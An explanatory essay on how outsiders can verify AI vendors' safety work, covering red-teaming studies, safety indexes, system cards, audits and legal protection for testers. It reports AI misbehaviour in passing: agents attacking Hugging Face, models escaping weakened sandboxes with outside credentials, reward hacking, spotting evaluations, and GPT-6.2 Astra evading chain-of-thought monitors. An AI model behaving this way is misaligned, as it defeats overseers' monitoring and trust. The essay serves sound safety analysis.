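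The public evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI's pre-release checks have worked fairly well, but the company introduced adequate checks for internal testing only after the damage. A better rule would require assessing a model's abilities and its test environment before the model first gets tools, whether or not anyone plans to sell it. OpenAI's new monitoring requirements and its checks before wider internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra partly meet that standard. The company is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

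Both gates depend on models behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is becoming less safe to assume. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when OpenAI was evaluating it, so a perfect score on honeypots like the ones it passed would now be less reassuring.

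## What outside researchers, raters and auditors can verify

Most of the public evidence about OpenAI's July tests came from the company itself or from investigators it gave access to. Other outsiders usually have less evidence. Companies often red team in confidential settings, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). The study relies on 22 interviews with practitioners because researchers can rarely watch the work directly. Academics, rating organisations and auditors each see a different part of a vendor's safety work, which limits what each can confirm.

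### Is red teaming security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater" (a display that reassures people more than it protects them). They examined six early exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They also surveyed the research literature and read public comments sent to NIST.

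The six red-teaming exercises differed widely. Some organisations tested once, while others used early results to plan further rounds. Many testers had only a vague goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers with limited time kept repeating the kinds of attack that worked easily, so harder risks might have gone untested. Only three of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one to a full set of 38,961 attacks. Companies usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts.

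In "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?", Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to theatre. They accept that companies may use it effectively behind closed doors. They could judge only what companies had disclosed, and their evidence predates today's agents.

They list questions for future exercises, covering the version tested, the acceptable level of risk, the resources used and who must fix the faults. Microsoft's later paper answers some of these. In it, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about AI red teaming and respond with lessons and case studies from their own work. But their image generator case gives neither the counts nor an acceptable result, so it would still leave two of the most important questions unanswered.

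### When managers want the defenders to win

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red teamers in China about their employers. The interviewees worked at technology companies, outside testing firms, universities and government projects. Eleven described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described cases in which it began just before release. By then, a finding that challenged the basic design could require expensive changes and delay the launch.

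One participant tested weather software and paused the sensors connected to its AI system, and the defenders had no way to repair the fault. Managers had at first considered using the team's fabricated weather disasters for publicity, but they later ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the participant said, referring to the defenders. Another participant's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that letting the defenders win would avoid trouble. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

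Some organisations tested mainly to satisfy regulators. One outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. Such a test can show that a company follows a rule about words, but it misses harms that don't involve a listed term. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would then be unlikely to single it out.

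These accounts can't show how often such things happen at Microsoft or Google. The sample is small, the participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. One participant thought Microsoft emphasized security more than companies that were trying to catch up. But the pressure has an obvious cause that isn't limited to China, since problems found late cost more to fix anywhere. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which introduces a red-teaming tool, also notes that industry red teams compete for time and attention within release cycles.

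Microsoft's central red team has some protection from this pressure because it is separate from the product teams. Working closely with those teams can also make attacks less effective. One of Ren's participants said red teamers who know how colleagues trained a model become less creative and tend to look for faults along the same lines.

### Testing too late, and testing without end

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that an AI company misses the purpose of red teaming if it only tests what it has already built. According to the paper, red teaming began as a way to challenge plans and should be applied at seven stages, from the first idea to the product's retirement. At the start, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and how someone might misuse the result. During design, it would ask how the parts could interact unexpectedly and whether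 the planned oversight could work.

The case for early red teaming is based on history and reasoning, with no trial comparing early and late red teaming. The failures at Microsoft and OpenAI give it some support, because Copilot's list of approved image sites and OpenAI's shared package store were both design decisions that someone could have questioned before any model was tested. Microsoft built Clarity for this kind of review. The complaint that AI red teams concentrate on models applies less to Microsoft, because about three quarters of the products in its 2025 paper were whole systems. Red teams also need to attack finished products, since CAISI's takeover of ChatGPT agent depended on faults in working software that a discussion of the plans might easily have missed.

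Even a well-timed red team with full authority can't test everything. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) compares the problem with testing ordinary software, where the number of possible paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2³⁰ paths, or about a billion. Testers can try only a sample, and any prediction about the rest depends on an assumption they can't check about how faults are distributed.

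The same problem is worse for a language model because it accepts almost any text. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that alignment training and red teaming can't deliver dependable guarantees, and that companies fill the gap with routines and public statements that make their safety claims acceptable. This is a strong objection to a vendor that calls its product safe without qualification, but a weaker one to a vendor that reports no failures in 300 attempts with a particular kind of attack, because that claim covers only what was tested.

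### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. According to the post, many of the most serious failures require specialist knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no single in-house team can fully supply.

Under EXTRA, Microsoft funds 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its red-team operations directly. Some of the laboratories study attacks on AI systems, while others study how AI can help defenders.

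Microsoft funds the university research through what it describes as unrestricted gifts, with no required product or result. That leaves researchers freer than a consulting contract would. But Microsoft chooses the recipients, and a laboratory that hopes for another gift has some reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The announcement includes neither the size of the gifts nor a commitment to publish what the specialists find in Microsoft's products.

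The alliance will therefore probably improve Microsoft's testing more than the public's ability to check it. Microsoft could improve both by letting the laboratories choose which products to attack and letting them publish all their results after a fixed period for repairs.

### What a safety grade measures

A public rating condenses scattered evidence into a form that lets customers compare vendors. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The index's summer edition, published in July, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

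Seven outside experts graded each domain from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points), ahead of OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). The index doesn't cover Microsoft or Apple.

Risk assessment is the domain closest to product testing. Its six indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, independent review of safety evaluations and bug bounties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in this domain. Other domains cover matters such as whistleblowing, company structure and plans for existential risk. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

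The institute collected evidence until 3 June from public sources such as model cards and benchmark results, and sent companies a survey to fill gaps. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A company can get credit for unpublished work only if it describes that work. If it doesn't, the panel has little basis for telling a thorough unpublished test from no test.

Companies also earn marks directly for openness, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. These include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. If the six domains counted equally, raising OpenAI's grade for information sharing from B- to A would add about 0.22 points to its total, more than half the gap between it and Anthropic, without any change to a product. Rewarding disclosure makes sense because outsiders can't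 check what a company keeps secret, but it means the grade combines how well a company behaves with how much it reveals.

Ratings of this kind are better at finding gaps in a company's rules. The index advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before that use became widespread. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the index on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents began to break into Hugging Face. The institute couldn't have predicted that attack from public documents, but it had noticed that OpenAI's rules were weaker for internal use than for release. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, which a reader can verify by comparing old and new documents.

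Gray Swan rates models by attacking them. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent of the time on an open Nvidia model. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest reward hacking rate, 0.8 percent across 25 scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8 percent of the time.

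These figures come much closer than a letter grade to what a customer needs, and they don't depend on what a vendor chooses to publish. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also rates. Twenty-five scenarios are also a narrow sample.

### Checking the newest models

A system card is useful as evidence only if readers can tell which version of the model the testers examined, whether its safeguards were on, how hard the attackers tried, how many trials they ran, which failures remained and who did the testing. The latest OpenAI and Anthropic models come with system cards, and Google released a safety report with Gemini 4 Argon. The newsletter writer Zvi called Google's report "robust" in *AI #190*, before he had reviewed it in detail.

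Outside testers have also published some of the missing context. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group tested several variants of OpenAI's model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test of Anthropic's latest model in which most tasks could be solved only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox. The table checks one published test of each company's model against the same items.

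| | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 | Google: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measured | Refusal to help evade biosecurity screening | Use of credentials or files outside a sandbox | Resistance to prompt injection |
| Version tested | An early variant, then launch candidates | Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Safeguards | Variants with safeguards on, partly off and fully off | Sandbox deliberately weakened | iAfrica doesn't specify |
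| Attacker's budget | 18 days from first access to final report | No outside attacker | Up to 15 attacks |
| Number of trials | SecureBio refers readers to its technical report | More than 1,800 scenarios | iAfrica doesn't specify |
| Failures remaining | None on this task in the updated variant | 3.1% of scenarios | 2.3% success rate for attacks |
| Testers | SecureBio, with access from OpenAI | Anthropic | Gray Swan, which says it funds its own public tests |

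Readers can't use the rates to rank the three models because each test measured something different. The table is more useful for showing what to ask before relying on any of the rates.

SecureBio's account shows why it matters which safeguards are on during a test. When OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade screening. GPT-6 Astra had refused more often in a similar test. Variants with the full production safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed that the model's own refusals had weakened. After SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. That is good evidence of a repair, but a test on new requests would be stronger evidence, because a developer can fit a model to the test that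 exposed a fault.

SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and finished on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so it had 18 days to act on the first findings but only four to act on the final report. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, after customers had begun to use the model.

Anthropic's models improved greatly within its own sandbox test. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 still went outside its limits in about 56 of roughly 1,800 scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent, which is too close to Mythos 5.2's rate to be a meaningful difference with that number of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes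 its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Three outside organisations, UK AISI, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. According to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the released one, a difference that the words "tested by METR" leave out. Testing the early version is a cautious way to measure capability, because customers get a less capable model. It is less helpful for measuring behaviour, which later training can change in either direction.

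Outsiders also find it hard to check the thresholds in a system card. Anthropic had biology teams use Mythos 5.2 in a research exercise and judged that the model hadn't reached the company's higher biological threshold. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, although no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what score would have changed it. Unless Anthropic publishes that score in advance, readers can check the results but not whether the company applied its rule consistently.

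OpenAI's cards report some unwelcome results. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes a finding that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This matters because OpenAI's new safeguards rely partly on such monitors.

A card may also change after publication. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its account of the honeypot test in which the model had never attacked the tempting targets. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the company clarified how the test related to the model's training and added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log, and other vendors should keep one.

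### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

Outsiders could verify more if they worked inside the companies they assess. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. By the end of the year OpenAI had an arrangement that Zvi described in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded".

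Some evidence already shows what inside access can achieve. Investigators from METR and Redwood disputed OpenAI's explanation of why its agents kept attacking, though the company had asked them to cover only one week. Embedded evaluators would need the freedom to follow a problem beyond the dates or systems they were first assigned. They would also need a right to publish, because readers can't learn from a disagreement that stays inside the company.

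METR has estimated that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. Zvi uses this estimate to dispute Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached one of the company's autonomy thresholds. The estimate concerned a different internal model, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but without it outsiders would have had little evidence beyond the company's own judgement.

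Outside auditors may get access under a voluntary White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Apple are not among the six. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An audit's independence depends on its terms, and an auditor has good reasons to be lenient if the company selects and pays it, sets its scope and decides what to publish.

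The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under EU law. Its safety chapter, which covers the most powerful models, calls for outside evaluators in some circumstances and has companies report to EU officials. The Future of Life Institute counts participation in the code among its indicators. Outsiders can easily verify whether a company has signed the code, but it is harder for them to verify how well the company follows it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so those audits can't yet provide evidence about any product.

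### A good process and a safe product

An auditor of the invented email assistant could confirm that its vendor wrote a threat model, made 2,000 attack attempts, reran old tests after each change and had a manager sign the release decision. The assistant could still leak passwords through calendar invitations, and someone would have to attack it or examine its permissions closely to find that fault.

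OpenAI's July attack shows the same gap at a real company. OpenAI's Critical rules didn't yet apply to any model, so an audit of whether staff had followed them could have found nothing wrong while agents were exploiting the package store.

Process audits are still valuable because they can reveal what attacks on the finished product would not. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. Only someone with access to internal records could tell how often leaders have used that power. An auditor could also check whether a red team's findings led to repairs, or whether a manager stopped an attack, as happened in the weather software case.

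An auditor can also count tests that a company never published. Suppose attacks succeed against a model 5 percent of the time, and the company runs ten separate tests of 50 attacks each. Each test has about an 8 percent chance of showing no successful attacks. The chance that at least one of the ten looks perfect is

1 − (1 − 0.95⁵⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

or 55 percent. If the company published only that one, every number in its card could be correct and the impression still false. An auditor with the full records would see the other nine.

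Attestation like Apple's can replace some of an auditor's checks on software, but not checks on how the model behaves. A useful audit of an AI product would combine records with fresh attacks on the version customers use. The auditor would choose the attacks and not disclose them to the vendor beforehand. The results would go out of date quickly. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 within about ten weeks of each other, so a yearly product test would miss most of the versions the company sold. An annual audit can, however, confirm that a company still follows its procedures.

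### Legal protection for independent testers

Auditors and embedded evaluators work by invitation. Aim Security examined Copilot without an invitation, and Dittmar and colleagues did the same with Apple's servers. Independent testers can find faults that a vendor didn't think to test for, but they take more risk. A vendor can close their accounts for sending attack prompts, and may threaten legal action if it considers the test unauthorised. OpenAI switched off account bans for government testers, but other researchers can't assume they will get the same exemption.

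A safe harbour would protect testers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules might require them to use only their own accounts and data, stop once they have demonstrated a fault, report it privately and give the vendor a fixed time to repair it. The vendor would promise not to sue or ban them for the test. A vendor could offer this in its terms of service, but it could also change those terms after an embarrassing report. A law would be harder to withdraw and could cover every vendor.

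Outside researchers have different interests from a vendor's own staff and can look at harms that a bounty doesn't pay for, so the case for such a law doesn't depend on their being better at the work. Apple's rewards for Private Cloud Compute, for example, cover attacks on its servers and leaks of user data, but Dittmar and colleagues also found that the model always chose the first of two identical CVs. A researcher who feared losing an account or being sued might not run that test, or might not report the result.

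Vendors can reasonably object that a criminal could claim to be a researcher, and that some successful attacks are dangerous to publish. Safe harbour rules can address the first objection by basing protection on conduct rather than job title, so that anyone who steals another person's data loses it. The second objection is harder to address, because a working jailbreak for biological weapons could do damage even if the person who found it meant well. The rules should therefore let researchers publish that an attack worked without publishing the method. Tests that need a model without safeguards, like SecureBio's, will still require the vendor's cooperation.

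Protection for outsiders wouldn't help an employee whose manager orders a red-team attack to be stopped. The employee's protection depends on whistleblowing rules, which the Future of Life Institute grades separately. It rated Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonably well but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that restricts criticism of an employer.
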